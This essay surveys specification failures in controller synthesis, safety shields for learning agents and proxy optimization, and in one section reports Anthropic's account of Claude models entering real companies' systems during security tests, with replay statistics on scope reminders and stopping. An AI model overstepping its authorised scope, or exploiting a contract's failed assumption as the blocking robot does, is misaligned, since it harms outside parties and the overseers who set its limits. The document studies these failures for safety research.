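Here G means "always", F "eventually" and X "at the next step", while ¬*r* W *g* means that no request comes until a grant does, and none ever comes if there is no grant. The assumption is that requests keep arriving for ever and that the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that the system grants every request at the next step.

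Suppose the system never grants anything. After its first request, the environment can either send another, which breaks the rule against repeating requests, or stop, which breaks the requirement that requests keep arriving. The assumption fails either way, so the formula is true and a synthesis tool may return this useless system as correct.

Bloem and colleagues compare several ways of scoring the possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

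| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, guarantee met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumption holds, guarantee broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the plain implication, never granting earns the top score. Error-resilient scoring gives it 1 and gives 2 to a system that grants every request on time, so never granting is no longer the best strategy in this example. But this scoring doesn't deter a coach who is about to lose, because injuring a player still raises the score from 0 to 1. Cooperative scoring does deter that coach, because a defeat earns 0.25 without an injury and 0 with one. However, a coach who could win only by injuring a player would still do it, for 0.75 instead of 0.25. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) likewise puts the system's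 guarantees ahead of the environment's assumptions, which is harder to defend when the assumption protects somebody.

Another approach is to change when the system loses. Many tools use GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that allows much faster synthesis than the full language. GR(1) separates safety conditions, which can be broken at a definite moment, from liveness conditions, which require something to happen again and again. On the strict reading of GR(1), a system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption. The system that never grants anything now loses, because it misses its first deadline while the environment still meets its assumptions. However, if the guarantee is only to grant each request eventually, the trick works again, because the system never reaches a moment when it has definitely failed.

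Designers can also look for the problem in advance. Bloem and colleagues describe a test by D'Ippolito and colleagues that checks whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does. A tool can run this test by swapping the roles of the system and the environment. The test is strict, since it also rejects specifications under which the system could interfere but doesn't need to. Maoz and Ringert's *Spectra* (2019) includes tools that help engineers with specifications of this kind.

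### The robot that parks in the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that a working tool produces such strategies. The paper uses a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The tool controls one robot, which must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. The specification assumes that another robot, which the tool doesn't control, keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. The other robot moves first on each turn. Each robot moves at most one cell and can't enter an occupied one.

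The task would be impossible without the assumption, because the other robot could stay in the middle column forever. The assumption makes a sensible strategy possible. The controlled robot starts in the lower right corner and the other in the lower left. The controlled robot waits until the other has climbed to the upper row, then moves to the lower middle cell. When the other reaches the upper right corner, the controlled robot goes up and across to the upper left. They then return in the same way.

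The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. If the other robot doesn't move at once, the controlled robot enters the middle passage and stays there forever. If the other robot sets off, the controlled robot lets it climb, then parks permanently in the lower left corner, which the other robot needs to revisit. In both cases the other robot can't continue its rounds, so the assumption is false and the contract holds, even though the controlled robot never reaches the upper left corner. The strict reading of GR(1) doesn't prevent this, because both robots' goals are liveness conditions.

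The standard algorithm in slugs returned a blocking strategy for every size of maze that Majumdar and colleagues tried. These strategies were also far simpler than those that let the other robot through, with 64 states rather than 5,799 in a maze with 20 rows. Selecting for small programs would therefore favour blocking. When the researchers made blocking impossible by letting the other robot jump over the controlled one and move two cells at a time, the standard algorithm produced strategies that completed the task.

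### Leaving the environment able to do its part

The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose is to require a non-conflicting strategy, one that always leaves the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions. Let *L* be the set of endless runs that can occur under the strategy, let *A* be the set of runs in which the assumptions hold, and let pfx stand for "all the finite beginnings of". The requirement is:

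pfx(*L*) = pfx(*L* ∩ *A*)

At every point in a run, it must still be possible to continue under the same strategy so that the assumptions hold. The parked robot fails this test because the other robot never returns to the lower left corner in any continuation. If a strategy passes the test and satisfies the contract, and the environment meets the assumptions whenever it can, then the assumptions and the guarantee both hold.

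No condition on single runs can express this requirement. If both robots stay in their starting corners forever, the record of that run is the same whether the controlled robot would have let the other pass or blocked its way. The two cases differ in the runs that did not happen, so non-conflictingness is a hyperproperty. For the same reason, an auditor who reads an agent's logs one at a time cannot establish that the agent leaves others room to act.

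The extra requirement adds little computation in theory. A GR(1) algorithm finds the states from which the system can win by recalculating sets of states until they stop changing. The standard algorithm nests three such calculations. It doesn't distinguish between states where the robot can force a visit to its own goal and states where it can keep the other robot from reaching the other robot's goal. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth calculation that does. With *d* alternating calculations over *n* states, the number of steps grows as *n*^⌈*d*/2⌉, where *d*/2 is rounded up, so it is *n*² for both three and four calculations. In practice, their algorithm took about ten times as long on the maze.

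A non-conflicting strategy leaves the environment some way to satisfy the assumptions, but the environment may not be able to use it. While the controlled robot waits in the lower middle cell, the other robot can go to the upper right corner but can't return to the lower left. If the other robot has to recharge in the lower left first, it is stuck, even though the model of the maze shows an open route to the upper right.

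### Four aims for a system

Assumptions also fail when nobody has sabotaged them. Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a good system:

- **Be correct:** meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy:** meet them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** where success depends on the environment's behaviour, still try.
- **Cooperate:** allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

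They illustrate two of these with a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, a system that is only correct may stop serving any of them. A system that isn't lazy would make the extra plane wait, or respond a little more slowly to everyone. A system that never gives up would also try to handle many more than 100 planes. It can't guarantee success, but it might succeed if the planes don't all signal an emergency together.

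None of the methods that Bloem and colleagues reviewed achieves all four aims. The table gives their verdict on nine of them.

| Method | Be correct | Don't be lazy | Never give up | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | yes | no | no | no |
| Strict reading of GR(1) | yes | no | no | partly |
| Error-resilient synthesis | yes | partly | no | no |
| Robust synthesis | yes | yes | no | no |
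| Best-effort strategies | yes | no | yes | no |
| Handing over to a human | partly | no | yes | no |
| Treating the environment as random | no | no | yes | no |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | yes | no | no | yes |
| Assuming rational players | no | partly | partly | yes |

Error-resilient synthesis keeps the full guarantees through a limited number of violations of the assumptions, as long as the system has enough time to recover between them. Robust synthesis ensures that a small violation of the assumptions causes only a small violation of the guarantees. Suppose a system must grant two kinds of request, but never both at once, and assumes that they never arrive together. If they do so once, the plain implication from assumptions to guarantees allows the system to ignore every later request. A robust system ignores one of the two and keeps granting later requests. A tool can build such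 a system by counting the steps at which the environment breaks the assumptions and those at which the system breaks the guarantees, then limiting the ratio between them, but this method doesn't work for liveness conditions.

Best-effort strategies rest on dominance. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds whenever the other does and also in at least one further case. A system that can't be sure of winning should at least avoid dominated strategies. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) assumes that every player does this, so a system has to win only against strategies that are not dominated for the other players. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) justifies this by calling a fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction", because real environments usually have goals of their own. However, the approach requires knowing those goals. Majumdar and colleagues regard this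 as a stronger assumption than theirs, which is only that the environment does its part unless the system prevents it.

Assume-guarantee synthesis builds two components together and requires each to work with any replacement for the other that meets the other's specification. For example, one component may send a signal at any step, and the other must repeat it one step later. A repeater that reads the signal works with every sender, while one that has learned to expect the signal every third step works only with a sender that keeps that schedule.

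Handing over to a human is the most familiar of these methods. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller that monitors whether the environment's moves match a strategy that could defeat the controller. It calls the operator only if they match, some steps before the failure.

### Repairing a contract after it fails

Some assumptions are in a contract only because the designer needed them. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) describes how tools find them. When no controller can meet the guarantees, the tool works out how the environment could defeat every controller, adds an assumption that forbids this, and repeats until a controller exists. Cavezza and colleagues remove assumptions that later ones have made redundant, because weaker assumptions let the controller work in more environments. Even the weakest such assumption is added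 because the controller needs it, and it may be false in the real environment.

In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start from a violated assumption. In their example, an arbiter shares a communication channel between two devices. The specification assumes that the channel is never locked, but somebody locks it. The arbiter must eventually grant each device's requests, never grant both at once, and grant nothing while the channel is locked.

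An earlier repair method dropped the assumption that the channel is never locked, along with the rule against granting access to a locked channel. A controller for the repaired specification exists, but it can ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption to "the channel is unlocked again and again". The arbiter can then wait for the lock to open and still meet all its guarantees.

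Their algorithm weakens the broken assumptions just enough to allow what happened. If no controller can then meet the guarantees, it finds a way for the environment to defeat them and weakens the guarantees to allow for that. It repeats this step until a controller exists. Among comparable repairs it prefers those that keep stronger guarantees, because otherwise it could always succeed by deleting the whole specification. In all five case studies it found repairs that preserved every original guarantee. But the repair comes after the violation, so it does not undo any harm the old controller has already done.

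### Tests that were not isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the testers asked a model to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. They told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. They did not tell it which systems the exercise covered, or restrict where it could look. They also prescribed no method, according to Anthropic's first report, published in July.

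This broad permission was reasonable only on an isolated network, where searching anywhere could not harm outsiders. Once the isolation failed, the same instructions no longer excluded strangers' computers. An assume-guarantee contract has the wrong effect here because it releases the agent from its obligations when an assumption fails, whereas the loss of isolation should have reduced the agent's freedom. The testers needed a rule that applied with or without isolation, such as "act only on the systems named in the task", and an instruction to stop and report if the named target became unavailable.

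The models did not cause the misconfiguration, and in July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, the evidence from that run one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Mythos 5 could continue its task only by treating a false assumption as true, whereas the coach gains by making an assumption false.

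Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with changes. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It acted against the company in 69% of replays, and in 67% when given further evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. These results support stating the scope explicitly, but they also suggest that software should enforce it, because the reminder was less effective when it came earlier.

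A false belief about isolation can't explain every unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Some of the models had no proper way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and went on to enter a third party's system. In another incident, the target shut down partway through and an internal research model went looking for it elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed this incident and gave the model permission to end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

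In the original run, the research model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and withdrew. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic describing the behaviour it most wanted as "recognizing that a target is real and stopping without being prompted". But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model withdrew within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its original withdrawal may have been luck.

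Anthropic now trains models on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both later models. The later models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

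## Computing the largest safe set of actions

Software that enforces limits on an agent has to step in before a violation becomes unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. But blocking every move towards the cliff might keep the car parked. The usual solution is to forbid an action only if it could take the agent to a point where it can no longer be sure of avoiding the bad outcome. Researchers call such a rule maximally permissive because it leaves the agent as many acceptable behaviours as possible.

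### Supervisors and locked doors

The idea comes from control engineering. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change through separate events. A controller called a supervisor can prevent some events, such as a machine starting a job, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. The designer specifies which sequences of events are legal. The supervisor can't always permit all of them, because after some legal sequences an event it can't prevent could make the sequence illegal. Ramadge and Wonham showed that designing a supervisor amounts to finding the largest set of legal sequences that uncontrollable events can't lead out of.

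If no uncontrollable event leads out of either of two sets, none leads out of their union, so the union of all such sets is the single largest one.

Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, applies this to a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each door is either for the cat only or for the mouse only. The supervisor can lock every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. In the largest solution, either animal may leave its room first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor locks the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor locks the cat in and opens only the rooms from which the mouse can get back.

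Ramadge and Wonham warn that a best solution doesn't always exist, and that accounting for communication delays can eliminate it. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) studied games between a controller and its environment, where the best solution is a most permissive winning strategy. They proved that one exists only in games that amount to safety games, in which the controller wins by never entering a forbidden position. They wanted permissive controllers because such a controller can take another action if a temporary fault rules one out, and because a designer can still restrict it later.

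Requirements to do something eventually don't fit this pattern. Suppose a booking agent must eventually book a trip. The strategy "wait up to five days, then book" meets the requirement, as it would with any other number of days. But a strategy that permitted everything these strategies permit would let the agent wait forever.

### The algorithm for absolute safety

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions and leaves all others alone. When the bad outcome must never happen, a designer can compute the most permissive shield by working backwards from the bad states:

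1. Let *X* be the set of bad states.
2. Add to *X* every state in which each available action has at least one possible result in *X*.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.
4. In every state outside *X*, allow exactly those actions whose possible results are all outside *X*.

Suppose the traveller already has a refundable ticket and asks the agent to swap it for a cheaper one. The only rule is that the traveller must never end up stranded.

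| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketed | keep the ticket | Finished |
| Ticketed | put a cheaper seat on hold | Holding |
| Ticketed | cancel the ticket | No ticket |
| Holding | pay for the new seat, then cancel the old ticket | Finished, or Ticketed if the hold has expired |
| Holding | cancel the old ticket first | Hold only |
| Hold only | pay for the new seat | Finished, or No ticket if the hold has expired |
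| No ticket | look for another seat | Finished, or Stranded if every seat has gone |
| Finished | do nothing | Finished |

At first *X* contains only Stranded. The first round adds No ticket, because the only action there may leave the traveller stranded. The second round adds Hold only, because paying may lead to No ticket. Holding stays out of *X*, since paying first leads to Finished or back to Ticketed. Ticketed stays out too, and the calculation stops.

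The shield therefore blocks cancelling the ticket at the start and cancelling it while the new seat is only on hold. Cancelling during the hold would usually turn out well, since the traveller would be stranded only if the hold expired and every other seat had also gone. The shield still blocks it because the agent could no longer guarantee a seat.

This shield always leaves the agent an allowed action, because step 2 would have added any state without one to *X*. It also blocks no action unnecessarily, because every blocked action might lead into *X*, where a demonic environment could force a bad outcome whatever the agent did. Each round adds at least one state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states.

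Alshiekh and colleagues used this method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, during which up to 2 litres a second can flow in while none flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, so the shield blocks opening it above 93. In all four test domains, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and they often learned faster.

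### Why tolerating a little risk breaks the method

The algorithm blocks an action if there is any chance, however small, that it leads into *X*. In a world where most actions carry some risk, this can leave the agent with very little to do. A designer might instead accept a limited probability of disaster, such as 5%, and look for the most permissive shield that keeps within it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in general no such shield exists. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to its possible results with known probabilities.)

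In the paper's example, the limit is 0.5 and the agent is placed on the left or right at random, with equal probability. On each side the agent can take a safe action or a risky one, and the risky one always ends in disaster.

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

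The first three policies are within the limit. Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent whose policy is safe because it would have been careful on the right. To avoid this, the shield must allow the risky action on the left and, by the same argument, on the right. It then permits the last policy, which is certain to end in disaster. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

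A shield observes only one run, but the probability of disaster also depends on what the agent would have done in the others. A checker that knew the agent's whole policy could add up the risk on both sides. "Risky on the left only" and "risky on the right only" are each safe to permit, but permitting both is not. The safe sets here therefore can't be merged into a single largest one, as Ramadge and Wonham's could.

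An older method blocks any action that is riskier than the safest available one by more than a set margin. This controls the risk at each step but not the total risk. In another example from Heck and colleagues, an agent can take up to three 10% risks in a row, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield, each of which gives up part of the ideal. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would behave as safely as possible in every branch it didn't reach. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it, and intervenes when the total would pass the limit. The risky action on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The total on the right is also 0.5, so the shield allows both. It never interferes with a safe policy, but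 it can allow an unsafe one.

A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would take the riskiest action in every branch it didn't reach, so it blocks the risky action on both sides. This keeps every agent within the limit, but it also blocks the two policies that take a risk on only one side.

A saturated shield is safe and can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left and another only on the right. A third kind allows it with probability at most *p* on the left and at most 1 − *p* on the right, which gives a total of 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. None of these shields permits everything that another does. The safety limit doesn't determine which one to use, so somebody has to decide where the agent may take risks.

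In practice, Heck and colleagues build towards a saturated shield from a log of the agent's past choices. They start with the shield for absolute safety and go through the log, adding each choice if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits is still within the risk limit. The order matters, because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more important one later.

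They can also build the shield while the agent is running. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and, if the calculations show that it is safe, allows it from the next run onwards. Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe, because the shield would then approve the risky action on whichever side the agent reached, and so would permit it on both.

### What the experiments found

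Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. On each task they ran three agents, each with three risk limits: a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The table shows five of the 36 combinations. Each cell in the last three columns gives the probability of disaster, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, both in per cent.

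| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Absolute safety | Fixed margin per step | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10 | 12.5 | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 20.2 |
| Power, greedy | 5 | 47.9 | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / 100 | 5.0 / 84.8 |
| Small drone task, greedy | 20 | 24.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 100 | 20.0 / 65.6 |
| Large drone task, greedy | 20 | 91.2 | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 20.0 / 74.3 |
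| Small drone task, random | 5 | 96.2 | 0 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 83.9 | 0 / 72.2 |

The fixed-margin shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, often because it allowed everything. The shields built from logs always stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than the other safe shields. The gain varied widely, however. In the corridor, they approved ten times as many of the greedy agent's choices as under absolute safety, but the random agent in the small drone task gained nothing. On the large drone task, the fixed margin was both safe and more permissive, though nobody could have guaranteed that in advance.

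The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the one for absolute safety. In the corridor, the optimistic shield allowed the random agent nearly every action, and the agent met disaster about 73% of the time, whether the limit was 5%, 10% or 20%.

Shields built during use were only slightly less permissive than those built from logs, and they handled at least 700 decisions a second. In most cases, the log-based shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. However, these worlds are small, and Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every probability in them.

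### What a shield leaves open

A shield guarantees only the property its designer specified. Itinerary E satisfies the traveller's two rules, so the maximally permissive shield still lets a price-minimising agent book it. When a property omits something important, the most permissive shield for that property allows every harmful option the property fails to rule out, whereas a less permissive shield might block some of them by chance.

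The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the world. If the designer of the ticket-swapping agent had forgotten that holds can expire, the calculation would have left the Hold only state out of *X*. The shield would then have let the agent cancel the old ticket first, and the traveller could have been stranded even though the shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their algorithm, which counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield. The guarantee then lapses, much as an agent's duties lapse when a contract's assumption fails.

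*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shield for absolute safety doesn't need a model with correct probabilities. The model just has to include every transition that can happen, and any extra ones only make the shield more cautious. This requirement is still hard to meet for an agent that browses the web, because no one can list everything a click might do.

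Another obstacle is that the computation needed for the standard construction grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the states and actions, as Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) point out in *Safety Through Permissibility*. They avoid both the model and the calculation by having the designer list unsafe actions directly, but the designer then has to recognise those actions without the algorithm's help. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for the next few steps. In a two-player game of Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but a shield computed this way can miss a trap that lies further ahead.

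The agent's reward determines which of the allowed actions it takes. The Snake shield kept its own snake from crashing into itself or its rival, but it allowed moves that made the rival crash. A snake rewarded for eating apples kept its distance and ate them, while one whose rewards encouraged reckless play began cutting off its rival. Heck and colleagues found the same influence in their tests. In the small drone task with a 20% risk limit, the greedy agent under its log-based shield ran the full 20% risk, while the timid agent ran 1.1%.

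*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter, a close relative of a shield, can still reach the best performance the safety limits permit. This is good for task performance, but it also means that if the reward is a poor proxy for what the principal wants, a shielded agent can pursue it just as effectively within the limits. How the agent should choose among the permitted actions is therefore a separate problem.

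### Agents that lean on their shields

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to be safe without it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this problem for a shield that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If the agent credits the reward to the unsafe action it proposed, it has no reason to stop proposing it, and unsafe proposals can become part of its best policy. Punishing the agent for such proposals helps but doesn't guarantee they disappear, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

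To measure the effect of removing a shield during training, Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks for 5,000 episodes, each a single attempt at the task. They removed the shield from some agents after the first 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. The table gives the number of episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule, averaged over the tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
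|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues describe the agents that lost their shield all at once as "overly reliant" on it, but these agents still broke the rule about half as often as those that had never had a shield, so they had learned something useful while shielded. Removing the shield gradually worked far better, because the agents received penalties for unsafe actions while the shield was still blocking most of them. Some violations remained, so this method would still be unsuitable where a single accident is unacceptable.

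The Snake experiments also suggest that agents trained with a shield come to depend on it. With its shield on, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for one trained without a shield. But when Könighofer and colleagues ran more advanced agents without shields, those that had trained with a shield did worse than those that had not.

Some agents also push repeatedly against the limit, and the filter's constant corrections make the controls jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) trained the agent with the filter in place and penalised it in proportion to the size of each correction, which reduced chattering and improved the agent's final performance. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) argues that the size of a correction can be a poor guide to danger, since a small correction may prevent a serious accident. It proposes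 instead penalising the agent according to an estimate of how unsafe each action would have been without the filter.

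## What optimization does to features the specification omits

The price-minimising agent books itinerary E because the price doesn't reflect what happens to the colleague. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and the result can be very bad if people care about one of them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

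Russell wrote that this happens "often", without saying when. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it must happen.

### The omitted-features theorem

In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, each measuring a feature that the principal values. In their example of a website that recommends videos, the features are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The principal's true value rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Every feature uses up a shared resource, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each feature also has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy that covers fewer than *L* features, and keeps raising it as far as the shared resource allows.

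Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a feature in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The loss can be modest. In the video example, the true value is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each feature 5, for a true value of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, an agent that maximises revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.07 and leaves the other two at zero, for a true value of about 14.1.

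The main theorem concerns unlimited losses. It requires that, for any value *u*, the states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least *u* form a compact set, which here means it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. An agent that keeps going in one direction therefore eventually runs out of resources or brings the true value below *u*. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits a feature eventually brings the true value below *u*, however low *u* is, provided the omitted feature's floor is low enough.

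The proof extends the earlier exchange. Among all the states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted feature a little and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. An agent that pushes the proxy as high as possible will therefore eventually reach a state worth less than *u*.

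The result depends mainly on three conditions. Because the features share a resource, a gain in the proxy requires a loss elsewhere, and the low floor allows the omitted feature to fall far. Compactness ensures that gains in the proxy can't make up for the loss indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness if the features contribute separately to value and resource use, and each unit of a feature always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Returns diminish in their sense when the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as a feature grows.

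### Two features and a budget of ten

Suppose the true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 10, and the proxy is *x* alone. The last two columns of the table show how much true value a small increase in each feature would add, per unit.

| *x* | *y* | True value | Value of more *x* (1/*x*) | Value of more *y* (1/*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1 |
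| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 100 |

The agent keeps moving down the table because *x* keeps rising. The final step raises the proxy by less than 1% and lowers the true value by about 2.3. As *y* approaches zero, ln *y* falls without limit, while ln *x* can never exceed ln 10, which is about 2.30. (The logarithm has no value at zero, which the model doesn't strictly allow, but the same reasoning applies.)

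If we add the single constraint that *y* must be at least 1, the agent stops at that limit, with *x* = 9 and *y* = 1, and the true value falls no further than 2.20. The constraint doesn't specify how much *y* is worth, or even that more of it is better. It also doesn't bring the agent back to the best allocation, *x* = 5 and *y* = 5.

### Incomplete objectives and incomplete constraints

An agent told to "maximise *x*" takes resources from *y*, which the objective omits, until none remain. A constraint can omit *y* without this effect. Suppose the agent has no objective and its only rule is that *x* must be at least 3. The rule permits ruinous allocations such as *x* = 9.99 and *y* = 0.01, but nothing pushes the agent towards them. If the agent spent the whole budget and picked *x* uniformly at random between 3 and 10, its average true value would be about 2.76.

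Once the agent also has an objective, it pursues that objective as far as the specification allows. With the same rule, an agent that maximises *y* stops at *x* = 3 and *y* = 7, for a true value of 3.04. An agent that maximises *x* keeps moving towards 10, and the true value falls without limit. The same thing happened under the traveller's two rules when the agent was told to minimise the price. Anyone checking a partial specification therefore has to check it together with the objective that will settle the open choices.

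Constraints protect only the features they cover. Suppose we add a third feature, *z*, so that the true value is ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z* with the same budget of 10, and the only constraint is still *y* ≥ 1. The agent now leaves *y* at 1 and takes from *z* instead. When *z* reaches 0.01, the true value is −2.41.

Knowing the agent's objective can also make a weak constraint sufficient. In the two-feature example, the rule *y* ≥ 1 would guarantee nothing if the choice were demonic, because a demon could bring *x* close to zero. An agent that maximises *x* would not do this, so for that agent the rule guarantees 2.20. This guarantee is only as strong as the evidence that training gave the agent that objective.

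### When the loss does not happen

The theorem depends on features competing for a resource. If *x* and *y* each had a separate budget of 5, an agent maximising *x* would have no reason to reduce *y*, though it would have no reason to protect it either. Even when features do compete, minimising the omitted one is sometimes best for the principal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true value is *x* + 2*y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the proxy is *y*. Spending the whole budget on *y* maximises both the proxy and the true value.

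Past data can mislead about which case applies. Projects with larger budgets may score higher on both *x* and *y*, so the two are correlated across projects, even though raising one lowers the other when the budget is fixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a correlation observed in one setting doesn't show that maximizing the measure will maximize the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization, because the outcome depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

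A high floor can prevent the loss too. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, both features have a floor of zero, and the agent maximises *x*. It ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. An agent that starts at 2 and 2 raises the true value from 4 to about 4.25, while one that starts at 3 and 3 lowers it from 6 to about 4.25. The resource limit and the true value satisfy compactness in both cases, so compactness alone doesn't predict whether optimization will leave the principal worse off.

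Neth also objects that compactness excludes any true value with a lower limit, although there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. Without the compactness assumption, a lower limit caps the size of the loss, but the agent still moves towards the worst outcome. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^−*v*) maps every value *v* into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps the order. Applied to the four rows of the table above, it gives 0.96, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09, and the value keeps falling towards 0.

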